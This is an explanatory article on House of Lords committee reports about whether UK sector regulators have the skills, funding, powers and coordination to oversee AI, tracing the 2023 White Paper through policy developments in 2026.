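# House of Lords committees on whether UK regulators can handle AI

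## Who regulates AI in the UK, and how do Lords committees check on them?

The United Kingdom has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. Since March 2023 the government has relied on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, such as the medicines regulator for medical devices and the financial regulators for banking. In February 2024 two committees of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, published reports relevant to whether these regulators have the staff, money, powers and coordination to do this. One committee asked regulators directly about AI, and the other studied regulators in general.

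### The 2023 White Paper

The arrangement goes back to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy under the Conservative government of the time. A white paper is a document in which the government explains a policy, often before it legislates. In the 2023 White Paper, DSIT asked regulators to apply five principles. Safety, security and robustness means that systems should work reliably and that somebody should keep checking their risks. Transparency and explainability means that people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the setting, how the AI reaches its results. Fairness rules out unlawful discrimination and unfair market outcomes. Accountability and governance requires clear lines of responsibility over the whole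 life of a system. Contestability and redress means that people whom an AI decision harms should be able to challenge it.

None of the five principles had legal force. Ministers argued that rigid new law could hold back innovation, and that regulators who knew their sectors would apply the principles more sensibly than a general statute could. They ruled out a new AI regulator because they expected it to cause confusion and clash with existing expert bodies. Instead, they said they might later legislate to oblige regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would then have to show that they had considered each principle, but could still decide that their sector needed no action. Ministers would introduce this duty when parliamentary time allowed, and not at all if their monitoring suggested that the voluntary version worked. Some regulators had already told DSIT that they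 lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, which is a fairly serious problem because the scheme depends on them doing so.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, counts around 90 regulators, excluding local authorities, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). They differ in legal form and funding. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a statutory corporation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is an executive agency of government, and the General Medical Council is a registered charity with powers from Parliament. Some regulators charge levies on the firms they oversee, while others depend on government funding. DSIT conceded in the White Paper that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", that enforcement might be inconsistent as a result, and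 that a confident regulator might stretch its remit to fill the gaps.

Its remedy was a set of "central functions", meaning teams inside government that would support and coordinate the regulators. DSIT promised seven:

- monitoring and evaluation, to find out whether the framework as a whole was working and to advise ministers on changes
- support for coherent implementation, which included guidance to regulators and a search for those that lacked the remit, powers or skills to apply the principles
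- cross-sector risk assessment, with a single register of AI risks
- support for innovators, including a "sandbox" in which firms could try out products with regulators' help
- education and awareness for businesses and the public
- horizon scanning for new developments in AI
- work to keep UK rules compatible with those of other countries

The design relied heavily on the teams in this list because, with no AI regulator, only they had the job of looking at the whole system. If a risk fell between two regulators' remits, the risk team was supposed to notice and work out who should deal with it. A small regulator with no technical staff was supposed to get help from the centre. The monitoring team's evidence would also settle whether the due-regard duty was necessary, and without that team ministers had no good way of knowing whether the voluntary approach had succeeded. Witnesses from the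 Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and techUK, a trade association, stressed the teams' importance in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee concluded that the White Paper's "entire success" rested on the teams, though they were slow to appear.

Four regulators already coordinated their digital work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. They scan for new technologies together, and by 2023 they were piloting a joint advice service for firms whose products fall under more than one of them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology praised the forum but pointed out that it had not been set up to run the central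 functions. More than eighty other regulators are not members.

### One hiring tool, several regulators

DSIT illustrated the problem with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to pick in the past. If it marks down women, the Equality and Human Rights Commission has an interest because the Equality Act 2010 prohibits sex discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office does too, because application forms contain personal data, and data protection law has rules on fair processing and fully automated decisions. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest because the company is a recruitment business.

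Each of the three bodies covers part of the same system, and their concerns can conflict. To check whether the software treats women or ethnic minorities fairly, the company may need sensitive personal data about its applicants, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. DSIT recognised this conflict between principles and left it to regulators' judgement. It hoped that the three bodies would write joint guidance on matters such as bias testing and routes of complaint, and said that government would support and encourage them to do so, but did not require it. The White Paper also gave the rejected applicant no new right or route to redress.

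Three years later Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who campaigns for AI legislation, used almost the same example. Opening a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reported in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he complained that young people were missing out on shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them, and that they would have little redress even if they knew. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is, but joint guidance and clear complaint routes were meant to deal with this kind of case.

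### The law in late 2026

The law has changed very little since the White Paper. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced a general AI bill, and regulators still have no statutory duty to have regard to the five principles.

After winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models in that year's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such bill. In the June debate, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, asked why. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators understand their own sectors. The Conservatives made much the same argument in 2023. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, had already objected that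 some of the worst risks originate earlier, when a company develops a model. Lord Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who meets AI in health, tax and education can expect consistent treatment. The minister replied that consistency is not always the first priority, but Hansard records no answer to his question about fields without a competent regulator.

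On 22 July 2026, however, the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department. DSIT had promised the central functions, but it no longer exists to answer for them.

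Ministers also show some signs of doubting the arrangement. In September a government spokesperson accepted that existing rules might not always be enough as AI improves, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill which, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But this power would go to the government and would do little to help an ordinary regulator investigate a hiring tool. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that international agreement on common principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on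 AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for such a bill. Ten days earlier, the government had replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members wanted comprehensive AI legislation, by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, so whether those regulators can cope matters about as much as it did in 2023.

### What a Lords committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate a subject and publish recommendations. The members choose a topic within their remit, invite written evidence from anyone, question witnesses in public and agree a report. They can appoint an expert adviser. The government must reply to the report in writing, normally within two months, and the House may debate it.

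A Lords committee cannot change the law, give a regulator more money or order one to hire data scientists, and ministers are free to reject everything it recommends. It also cannot count on a minister turning up. The Department for Business and Trade sent nobody to give oral evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, despite having ample notice and although accountability to Parliament was one of the inquiry's main themes. The committee could do little beyond stating its disappointment in print.

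The follow-up was also slow. Bishop (2024), writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that the government's reply was due in April and doubted that it would be positive. The reply came on 16 May, according to the timeline of UK Parliament's *UK Regulators* inquiry. The Lords did not debate the report until 9 September, seven months after publication and two months after a general election had removed the ministers it was written for. Lord Hollick's motion, in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024), asked the House to "take note" of the report, wording that commits the government to nothing. A committee's real strength is probably that it gets answers onto the public record. When peers write to a regulator about its staffing, it will usually reply, and anyone can then read the reply.

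### What earlier Lords reports said

Peers had worried about regulators' digital skills for some years before the White Paper. In 2018, a temporary committee on AI reported in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that blanket AI regulation would be inappropriate and that existing sector regulators were best placed to act, the position the government took five years later. The committee also warned that the extra burden on regulators could be substantial, and it wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether they, and the Information Commissioner's Office in particular, had enough resources. The House of Lords Liaison Committee followed up with a second report in 2020, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, which kept the preference for sector regulators and recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office develop a training course on AI and data for other regulators' staff.

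Two further reports dealt mainly with coordination. In *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), the Lords Communications Committee found that more than a dozen regulators had some digital remit but none oversaw the whole, so it proposed a new Digital Authority to coordinate them. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee's report*, ministers called the committee's recommendations "closely aligned" with their own approach and pointed to the independent regulator they were already planning for online harms. The Digital Authority was never created. Regulators formed the DRCF in 2020, and in *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable* (2021) the same committee, by then the Communications and Digital Committee, asked for the forum to have a statutory basis and for a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation.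 Complaints about skills, money and coordination were therefore familiar by the time DSIT based its policy on existing regulators.

### The two inquiries of 2023 and 2024

The Communications and Digital Committee, which covers the media, digital and creative industries, held an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It examined what the UK needed to do about them over the next one to three years. Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the committee during the inquiry, and Baroness Keeley was chair by June 2026. The inquiry page for UK Parliament's *Large language models* gives 5 September 2023 as the deadline for written evidence and 28 November as the date of the last hearings. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised it. It published its report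 on 2 February 2024.

Regulators were only one of the inquiry's topics, alongside copyright, security risks and competition between AI developers. In its call for evidence, the committee asked whether regulators had enough expertise and resources to respond to language models, focusing on the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It later wrote to ten regulators about their readiness. The committee considered a law aimed solely at language models and thought it premature. Wider AI legislation was outside the inquiry's scope, so the committee's support for the White Paper's approach is weak evidence on whether the UK needs a general AI act.

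The Lords set up the Industry and Regulators Committee, chaired by Lord Hollick, in May 2021. Its remit was to examine industrial policy and "scrutinise the work of UK regulators". On 18 October 2023 it opened an inquiry into regulators in general, not AI specifically, and it reported on 8 February 2024, six days after the report on language models. The committee asked whether regulators had clear duties, enough independence, sufficient money and skills, and proper accountability to Parliament. It proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance to help Parliament hold regulators to account. The inquiry excluded regulators that answer to the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Two of the committee's members knew digital policy well. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the 2018 AI committee, and Lord Gilbert had chaired the Communications Committee for its 2019 and 2021 reports.

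## What did the Communications and Digital Committee find when it questioned ten regulators?

On 14 September 2023 Baroness Stowell wrote to ten regulators to ask how they were preparing for the work the White Paper gave them. All ten answered in October, and the committee published their letters on 15 November, according to UK Parliament's list of correspondence. The respondents' seniority varied widely, from the two deputy governors who signed the Bank of England's letter to the public affairs adviser who answered for the Advertising Standards Authority.

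The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee drew on these letters, along with hearings and written evidence, in its report's chapter on making the White Paper work. It found large differences in regulators' remits, powers, money and expertise, and concluded that relying on them would work only if they had proper resources and powers.

### How many AI specialists did the regulators have?

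The committee put the regulators' answers about staff into a table, which is shortened here. AI governance specialists work on rules for AI, while data scientists build or use it. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time posts count as one.

| Regulator | AI governance specialists | Data and technical staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0, though 20+ staff do related work | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts | Recruiting |
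| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 9 | No figure; "a much larger number" work on AI-related issues | Under review |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | 0 | 0 | Wants data scientists but has little money for them |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | 0, though many staff work on AI projects | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
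| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology posts |
| Ofqual (exams) | 0 | No figure; "a range of data experts" | Under review |
| Bank of England, including the Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5, plus a large working group | 82 data scientists, plus machine learning experts | None |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No figure | 75+ data scientists, 3 in an AI lab, 9 on sandboxes, 5 on emerging technology | None |
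| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists | Under review |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists in 2024 |

Six of the ten regulators had no AI governance specialists. Three others had 12 between them, nine of them at the ICO. The regulators had far more data scientists, but about nine in ten of those in the table worked for Ofcom, the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority. The EHRC had neither kind of specialist, even though discrimination is one of the best-known risks of AI.

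The exact numbers are only a rough guide. The committee called the table "indicative", and the regulators described their own staff in their own categories. Ofcom reported no specialists but had more than 20 people whose work touches on AI governance, so the medicines agency's 1.5 specialists hardly make it better prepared than Ofcom. The Bank's 82 data scientists worked mostly in monetary policy and in the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. Someone who models inflation could probably learn to inspect a bank's lending algorithm faster than most people, but inspecting algorithms isn't part of their job.

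Ofcom's own figures also differ. On 25 October 2023, twenty days after the date of Ofcom's letter to the Lords, its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs that about 50 of its roughly 1,350 staff worked in data science and machine learning, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The Lords table has 60. Dawes said that Ofcom had further experts in areas such as computer vision and age estimation, so Ofcom may have counted different people in each figure. On either figure, specialists made up around 4% of its staff. Dawes thought this was enough for Ofcom's existing duties but said that it would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI.

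The choice of regulators matters more than a gap of ten people at Ofcom. The ten regulators included all four members of the DRCF, which are among the best-equipped in the country. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 17 October, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, were in a fairly good position, but that a "very long tail" of dozens lacked similar powers. If he was right, the table probably makes UK regulators as a whole look better staffed than they were.

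### Skills, powers and sanctions

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that regulators repeatedly mentioned a lack of expertise for technical audits, which examine how an AI system works and performs rather than its paperwork. Regulators also reported gaps in their powers to get information from developers and to examine AI in the setting where people use it. It is hard to tell how widespread these gaps were, because the committee did not say how many regulators had each problem and cited only evidence from the Solicitors Regulation Authority for this finding.

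The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave a mixed picture of its ability to handle AI. In a letter to Baroness Stowell on 9 October, it said it had put itself "on the front foot" over AI (CMA, 2023). *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2023) records that when the CMA's Hayley Fletcher appeared on 21 November, Stowell pointed out that the same letter described a limited ability to interrogate AI in investigations, particularly when testing algorithms. Fletcher answered that competition and consumer law applied to every firm in the AI supply chain. She accepted that there were some limitations but thought the CMA had the tools it needed so far. Her point about the law was fair, but a regulator can have authority over a company and still be unable to work out what the company's model is doing.

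The EHRC's main problem was money. Anna Boaden, its policy director, did not think its powers were insufficient, though nobody had tested them on AI. Its budget had not risen in ten years, which she said amounted to a real-terms cut of about 30%, and she expected AI court cases to cost far more than it could afford. People who suffer discrimination have to prove it, so a rejected job applicant would have to show that an algorithm was biased when even its developers may not fully understand it. The EHRC was the regulator best placed to help, but it could not pay for the case. The medicines agency also told the committee that demand was outgrowing its capacity.

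Regulators' legal powers varied as much as their staffing. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said that some regulators can write their own rules and others cannot. Some have limited powers to demand information, and some must go to court before they can enforce anything, which makes it hard to act quickly. The committee worried that similar harms from language models would therefore have very different consequences in different sectors.

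On 28 November the Bishop of Leeds asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what would happen to a business that ignored the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said the business might well be breaking an existing rule, in which case existing sanctions would apply. If not, he said, the case would be evidence that the government needed to regulate. His answer, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), implies that some gaps would get attention only after a company had exploited them.

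No regulator was clearly responsible for some problems. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that no regulator was directly responsible for the accuracy of language models, for bias in them or for whether people can interpret their results. Birtwistle said that no regulator oversees central government's administration of tax and benefits. He also said that the UK had no recruitment or employment regulator, which is slightly overstated because the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate covers recruitment businesses. Responsibility for deepfakes was also unclear. Dawes told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Ofcom had no general remit over disinformation. It could act against a broadcaster that showed a fake video, and the new online safety law would require platforms to tackle foreign interference in elections, but these rules did not cover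 most deepfakes.

The committee recommended that the government give the main AI regulators a standard set of powers to gather information about AI processes and to carry out technical, empirical and governance audits, with sanctions strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing. It also recommended that the central functions work with regulators on guidance for issues that fall outside any one sector.

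Standard powers would deal with the differences Ostmann described, but the committee did not specify which regulators counted as "main" or how large the penalties should be. Katherine Holden of techUK was more cautious, as she thought many regulators already had sufficient powers over language models and wanted a detailed review of the risks before Parliament added more. Her position seems reasonable for the ICO or the CMA, but less so for the regulators in Birtwistle's long tail.

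### Can regulators reach the companies that build the models?

A company that sells an AI product often builds it on a base model, a general-purpose model from another developer. Zoë Webster of BT told the committee she feared that people would hold BT accountable for faults in a model when BT did not know what data the developer had used or how the developer had tested it. Microsoft argued that developers could not manage the risks of many later uses that they barely see. Both complaints are plausible, but if regulators accepted both, nobody would be responsible.

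Each regulator at the November hearing gave a different answer. Stephen Almond said that the ICO could act against both developers and users of models, as long as they processed personal data. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is responsible, and the ICO assesses this separately for each operation. For instance, a developer that collects personal data to train a model is responsible for the training, while a company that buys the model is responsible for the data it then enters.

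Ofcom concentrates on the services that people use, and its representative, Yih-Choung Teh, indicated that it would do the same when Baroness Harding asked about a children's app that contained a language model. She asked whether the model's developer had any liability, and he said that would depend on how the service dealt with the consumer. Boaden thought that the EHRC could in principle reach the whole supply chain, but foreign developers would raise questions of jurisdiction. The committee suspected that the EHRC might have to ask for information about a base model through the company using it, and was unsure how well this would work.

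Even a regulator with power over the developer may solve only part of the problem. Birtwistle gave the example of the medicines agency, which can look all the way up the supply chain. It could tell a developer that a model must not discriminate when used in a medical device, but it could do nothing about the same model in other products. Several regulators might then have to deal with the same fault, and some of them would have no power over the developer.

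The committee decided that developers bore some responsibility because they could foresee misuse and their customers knew little about how the models worked, but that the extent of their liability was unclear. It asked the government to refer the matter to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales. John McDermid, a professor who gave evidence on safety, had suggested the referral. He explained that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as faulty maintenance. Liability is harder to assign for language models because another company may customise the model before anyone uses it. The committee wanted the review to include open access models, which other people can obtain and modify, and asked ministers for an initial position and a timetable in the meantime.

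### The slow start of the central functions

The central functions were supposed to help with many of these problems. On 21 November, almost eight months after the White Paper, Harding asked the regulators whether the central risk team existed yet. Teh said people in DSIT were working on it and talking to Ofcom, but he did not yet know what form it would take. Almond said he was "keen to see progress", and Harding thanked him for his diplomatic answer.

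A week later, Lizzie Greenhalgh, the DSIT official in charge of AI regulation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the risk team was in place. DSIT had set it up first and was still setting up the parts that would support regulators and help them share knowledge. She did not know its budget. In the same session, Camrose said the government had committed £400 million to the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

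DSIT later told the committee that the central functions had 23 staff. Ten evaluated risks, and the other 13 worked on AI analysis, coordination with regulators and delivery. That is very few people for around 90 regulators. When peers asked witnesses in October what the central functions might cost, Holden suggested tens of millions of pounds a year. Birtwistle said the UK funds regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines on that scale.

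The committee called the pace "inadequate" and blamed the government's priorities. Elsewhere in the report, it argued that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety, and the contrast with the institute's funding supports this reading. Its statement that regulators were "unaware" of the central functions' status seems slightly harsh, given that Teh said Ofcom had no trouble engaging with DSIT. Birtwistle gave peers a milder explanation for the delay, saying that the arrival of foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products) had disrupted officials' timetable. Still, regulators could not plan around a service without knowing what form it would take. The committee asked DSIT to prioritise staffing the teams that support and coordinate regulators, and to publish an update on its progress.

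Witnesses also disagreed about where to put the central functions. Holden wanted them independent of ministers so that they would survive an election or a reshuffle. Almond preferred them inside government or close to it, because some gaps need new laws and ministers can easily ignore advice from a distant body. The committee made no recommendation on this.

### Mandatory tests for the most powerful models

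In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early access to their models for safety research. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee welcomed such commitments but thought it naive to rely on them in the long term. OpenAI's leadership crisis that November had shown that the people who make a deal with ministers can be replaced overnight. Camrose also confirmed that no Chinese company had signed up to safety testing with the UK. The committee could find no clear set of powers to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model once it had been released.

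The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The AI Safety Institute would develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. Developers would share the results with the government and, where appropriate, regulators. The authorities could enforce safety recommendations and suspend a release. If there was a credible threat to public safety, they could also recall a model or order websites to take it down.

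The committee's own evidence shows some difficulties with the proposal, although the argument against voluntary promises is strong. It was hard to decide which models to test. The committee considered size, computing power, cost and capability, and thought capability probably mattered most but was the hardest to measure. The government's chief scientific adviser had said that AI did not yet have tests comparable to even the first stage of a medicine trial. Take-down orders would be of limited use against open access models, since Google DeepMind told the committee that the spread of their capabilities is irreversible. Powers to block or recall a model would almost certainly need an act of Parliament, but the committee thought it was too early for extensive legislation on language models alone.

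### Standards and private auditors

Witnesses told the committee that sector regulators could not directly evaluate every model and every use, and should not try. The committee proposed a system of accredited standards and auditors instead. Standards would come first, because auditors need something to measure systems against. They might cover areas such as bias, security, data origin and incident reporting. Accredited private firms would then check companies against the standards, much as auditors do in finance. Regulators could use the same methods in their own investigations and draw on the same pool of experts.

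The committee also wanted developers to publish key facts consistently on model cards, short documents that describe how a model works and how people should use it. BT had suggested a standard version, which would have eased Webster's worry about models she knew little about. Finally, the committee said the government should require bidders for relevant public contracts to show that they met high standards.

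This is probably the most practical response to the shortage of audit skills, because 90 regulators would not each have to build a full technical team. But the suggestion of private auditors relied partly on evidence from Holistic AI, an audit firm that stood to gain from it. A regulator without data scientists might also struggle to judge whether a private auditor had done a good job. Regulators were less sure about a single standard. Almond did not expect one to fit every case, and Teh wanted to know what an assessment was for before agreeing how to do it. Boaden left the question of a standard to her colleagues from other regulators. The committee warned that audits must not become a tick-box exercise.

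### Why did the committee still support the White Paper?

The committee still supported the White Paper's overall approach. In October Ostmann backed ministers' argument for using existing regulators, because the risks of AI depend heavily on how it is used. For example, a language model that writes poetry is much less dangerous than one that recommends medical treatment. He added that existing rules apply to AI even if they weren't written for it.

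The committee also did not think the UK could simply copy another country, because the UK lacked the EU's large customer base, the market power of the United States and China's political objectives. A comprehensive law could take years. The EU had begun work on its AI Act in 2019 and did not expect it to take effect until about 2025. The committee also feared that an extensive law might accidentally stifle innovation while language models were still so new.

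Several witnesses disagreed, at least in part. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wanted governments to start early and not give developers a "free pass". She argued that medicines and airlines showed that regulators can deal with complicated technology. The Glenlead Centre also supported legislation. It thought that without legislation the UK would end up following other countries' rules, because businesses would comply with the strictest ones.

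Birtwistle objected more directly to the White Paper. He agreed that regulating AI close to the point of use had real advantages, but said it needed well-resourced regulators with enough powers, coverage of every important field and good coordination. His institute's research strongly suggested that the UK lacked these. He also called the proposed due-regard duty "very minimalistic" and told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He suggested requiring regulators to report to Parliament on how they applied the principles, with objectives to measure them against. He had no firm view on whether the missing functions belonged in a new body, in the central functions or with existing regulators. Neither of the other two witnesses that day argued for a single AI regulator.

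In November, the Bishop of Leeds asked the regulators how they could say both that AI was moving too fast to predict and that the existing system could cope with it. Teh saw no contradiction. He said that newer laws such as the Online Safety Act require companies to assess and reduce their own risks, so Ofcom does not need to foresee every problem itself. This is a good answer for Ofcom, which had received new duties and hired people to carry them out, but it is much less reassuring for a regulator like the EHRC.

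## What did the Industry and Regulators Committee find about regulators' skills and money?

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee looked at the same shortages of money and skills across many more regulators. Its report, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, is about regulators in general, and only three of the 41 paragraphs in its chapter on resources and skills mention AI. In those paragraphs, an executive at the drug company MSD said that AI specialists were hard to recruit, Microsoft asked the government to fix gaps in regulators' technical abilities, and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professionals, said that keeping up with AI was a challenge. The rest of the chapter covers areas such as water, medicines and charities. It still matters for AI because a regulator that struggles to hire ordinary IT staff will probably find it even harder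 to hire machine learning experts.

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee does not appear to have held an inquiry on AI. Its publications up to May 2024 deal with subjects such as sewage, net zero and universities, and its two latest reports are on economic growth and the defence industry. AI came up in November 2025, when members asked two academics how new technology was changing companies and regulators, according to Insurance Times.

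### Levies and grants

The Financial Conduct Authority collects levies from the firms it regulates and decides for itself how much money it needs. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services, charges fees. Ministers fund the Health and Safety Executive, and the Charity Commission has to negotiate its budget with the Treasury. The ICO gets both fees and a government grant.

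These arrangements affect how quickly a regulator can respond to something new. A levy-funded regulator that needs ten data scientists can usually raise its charges, but one that depends on a grant has to persuade ministers, who may have other priorities. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that central government could "in effect, starve the regulator", and gave the Gambling Commission and the Environment Agency as examples. Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of Ofcom, said that Ofcom's power to raise money from its own sector was "enormously important". She contrasted Ofcom with the CMA and the water and energy regulators, whose resources the annual spending round can limit.

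Marcus Bokkerink, then chair of the CMA, said that government funding did not affect its independence and that he would tell the committee if ministers ever attached conditions to the money. He may well have been right about the CMA, but ministers can leave a regulator's decisions alone and still give it too little money to investigate anything.

The ten regulators' answers about their AI staff partly fit Randell's argument. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, which both charge levies, were among the best staffed, while the EHRC, which depends on government money, had no specialists. But data science is also routine in communications and finance, so funding is probably only part of the explanation.

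Several witnesses said that regulators were short of staff or money. Nicola Smith of the Trades Union Congress said that the UK had 20 inspectors for around 40,000 employment agencies. Those inspectors would probably struggle to examine the agencies' shortlisting software as well. MSD's Virginia Acha said that a lack of resources at the medicines agency had considerably delayed clinical trials. Others pointed out that regulators had taken on work from the EU after Brexit without a matching increase in funding. David Mendes da Costa of Citizens Advice worried that Ofcom, which had just taken on online safety duties in addition to broadband, broadcasting and post, might give some issues lower priority.

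The Department for Education, by contrast, said it was confident in all its regulators and had obtained £17.2 million for Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, to take on new work in supported accommodation. The committee nevertheless concluded that "a number of regulators" appeared to lack the resources for their existing jobs. It did not say how many or compare their budgets with their workloads. Trade unions have an obvious interest in better-funded regulators, but companies made the same complaint, and their evidence is harder to dismiss because they would often pay part of the cost.

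### How much does pay matter?

A regulator with enough money may still be unable to hire the people it wants. Hodgson said that private companies might pay more than four times what Ofcom could. Ofcom paid perhaps a third more than the civil service rate, which some other regulators could not exceed. On these figures, a job that pays £60,000 in the civil service would pay about £80,000 at Ofcom and over £320,000 at a private company. A gap that large can hardly be typical, and she probably had senior people or rare specialists in mind.

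Bokkerink said that some other regulators could pay 30% to 50% more than the CMA. He was very confident in the CMA's existing staff, but his "one biggest worry" was whether it could attract and keep specialists in future. The percentages are two chairs' estimates, not results from a pay survey, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

The Charity Commission said the problem was worst for regulators that are funded by taxpayers and have to follow civil service pay limits. Several other regulators, including the ICO and the Civil Aviation Authority, said that public sector pay rules could leave them short of skills, including in new technologies. Regulators also have difficulty keeping staff. John Penrose, a Conservative MP, pointed out that regulators' staff become very valuable to the firms they used to regulate, and other witnesses complained that high turnover left regulators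 with little institutional memory.

Not everyone thought pay was the main problem. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), said regulators sometimes overdo the argument for paying market rates, although he called it "a fair point". His colleague Richard Sullivan-Jones said the regulators the NAO audits have many skilled and experienced people, with gaps mainly in areas of change. Randell thought it was a mistake to believe that pay attracts the best people, because they want a sense of social purpose. He was optimistic that regulators would keep finding them. The Institute for Government argued that regulators often can't buy the skills they need from the private sector and have to develop them in-house.

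Randell may be optimistic partly because he chaired a regulator that sets its own budget. The Institute for Government's argument for growing skills in-house is strong for regulatory judgement, such as knowing when to open an investigation, which few people learn in a technology company. It is weaker for testing machine learning models, which companies routinely teach. Growing skills in-house also works only if people stay, which depends partly on pay.

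### Assessments, pay and pooled staff

The committee's first remedy was to make shortages public. The government already reviews public organisations periodically through Public Body Reviews. The committee wanted each review of a regulator to include a published assessment of whether it had enough resources, and to consider whether it could raise its own money. The committee also wanted any regulator given new responsibilities to publish an estimate of what they would require. If the regulator could not afford them, the government would have to explain how it would fill the gap.

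This would have been useful for AI, but it is unclear whether the 2023 White Paper would have triggered it. Its principles were voluntary, so ministers could have argued that they had not given regulators any new responsibilities.

The committee wanted the same reviews to check whether regulators could attract the staff they needed. If they could not, it said, ministers should give them more freedom to depart from civil service pay scales. Acha said the United States had given some of its regulators this freedom. Dame Meg Hillier, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, did not want "a golden escalator of pay", but thought it better to pay the proper rate than to hire very expensive consultants.

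The committee also suggested that regulators with the same shortages pool their resources, possibly in centres of excellence. techUK liked the idea because experts were scarce and sharing them would avoid long recruitment exercises. Some witnesses wanted the DRCF, through which four regulators coordinate their digital work, to admit others such as the medicines agency. Randell called it a good forum, but thought other areas needed new forums that were more formal, better resourced and more open about their work.

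Bokkerink saw definite benefits in pooling, but he said that regulators compete for the same people. A regulator that has finally hired a good data scientist has little reason to lend that person to another regulator. A shared centre could stop regulators from bidding against each other, and would help a small regulator that needs an AI expert for only a few weeks a year. But if the centre paid civil service rates, it would have the same trouble hiring as the regulators, and if it paid more, it might take their staff. The committee did not specify who would employ the staff or whose cases would come first.

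Regulators could also take secondees from industry. The Regulatory Reform Group wanted businesses and consumer groups to send experts "en masse", and Michael Gibbons of Bluefield Solar Income Fund thought regulators could manage the conflicts of interest. The committee agreed that these conflicts needed managing, and suggested placing industry staff in centres of excellence rather than directly with their own sector's regulator. This might work well for an energy engineer but would probably help less with AI, because the same few developers supply models to many sectors and a secondee from one of them could have a conflict in almost any sector.

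### The proposed Office for Regulatory Performance

The committee's most ambitious proposal was to set up an independent body by law, the Office for Regulatory Performance, to help Parliament check how well regulators perform. The committee found that select committees usually look at a regulator after something has gone wrong. Lord Hollick said in the September 2024 debate, recorded in Hansard, that each inquiry has to start from scratch. The office would review regulators routinely and give each an annual report card. It could have asked about AI staff every year, whereas a committee sent ten letters once.

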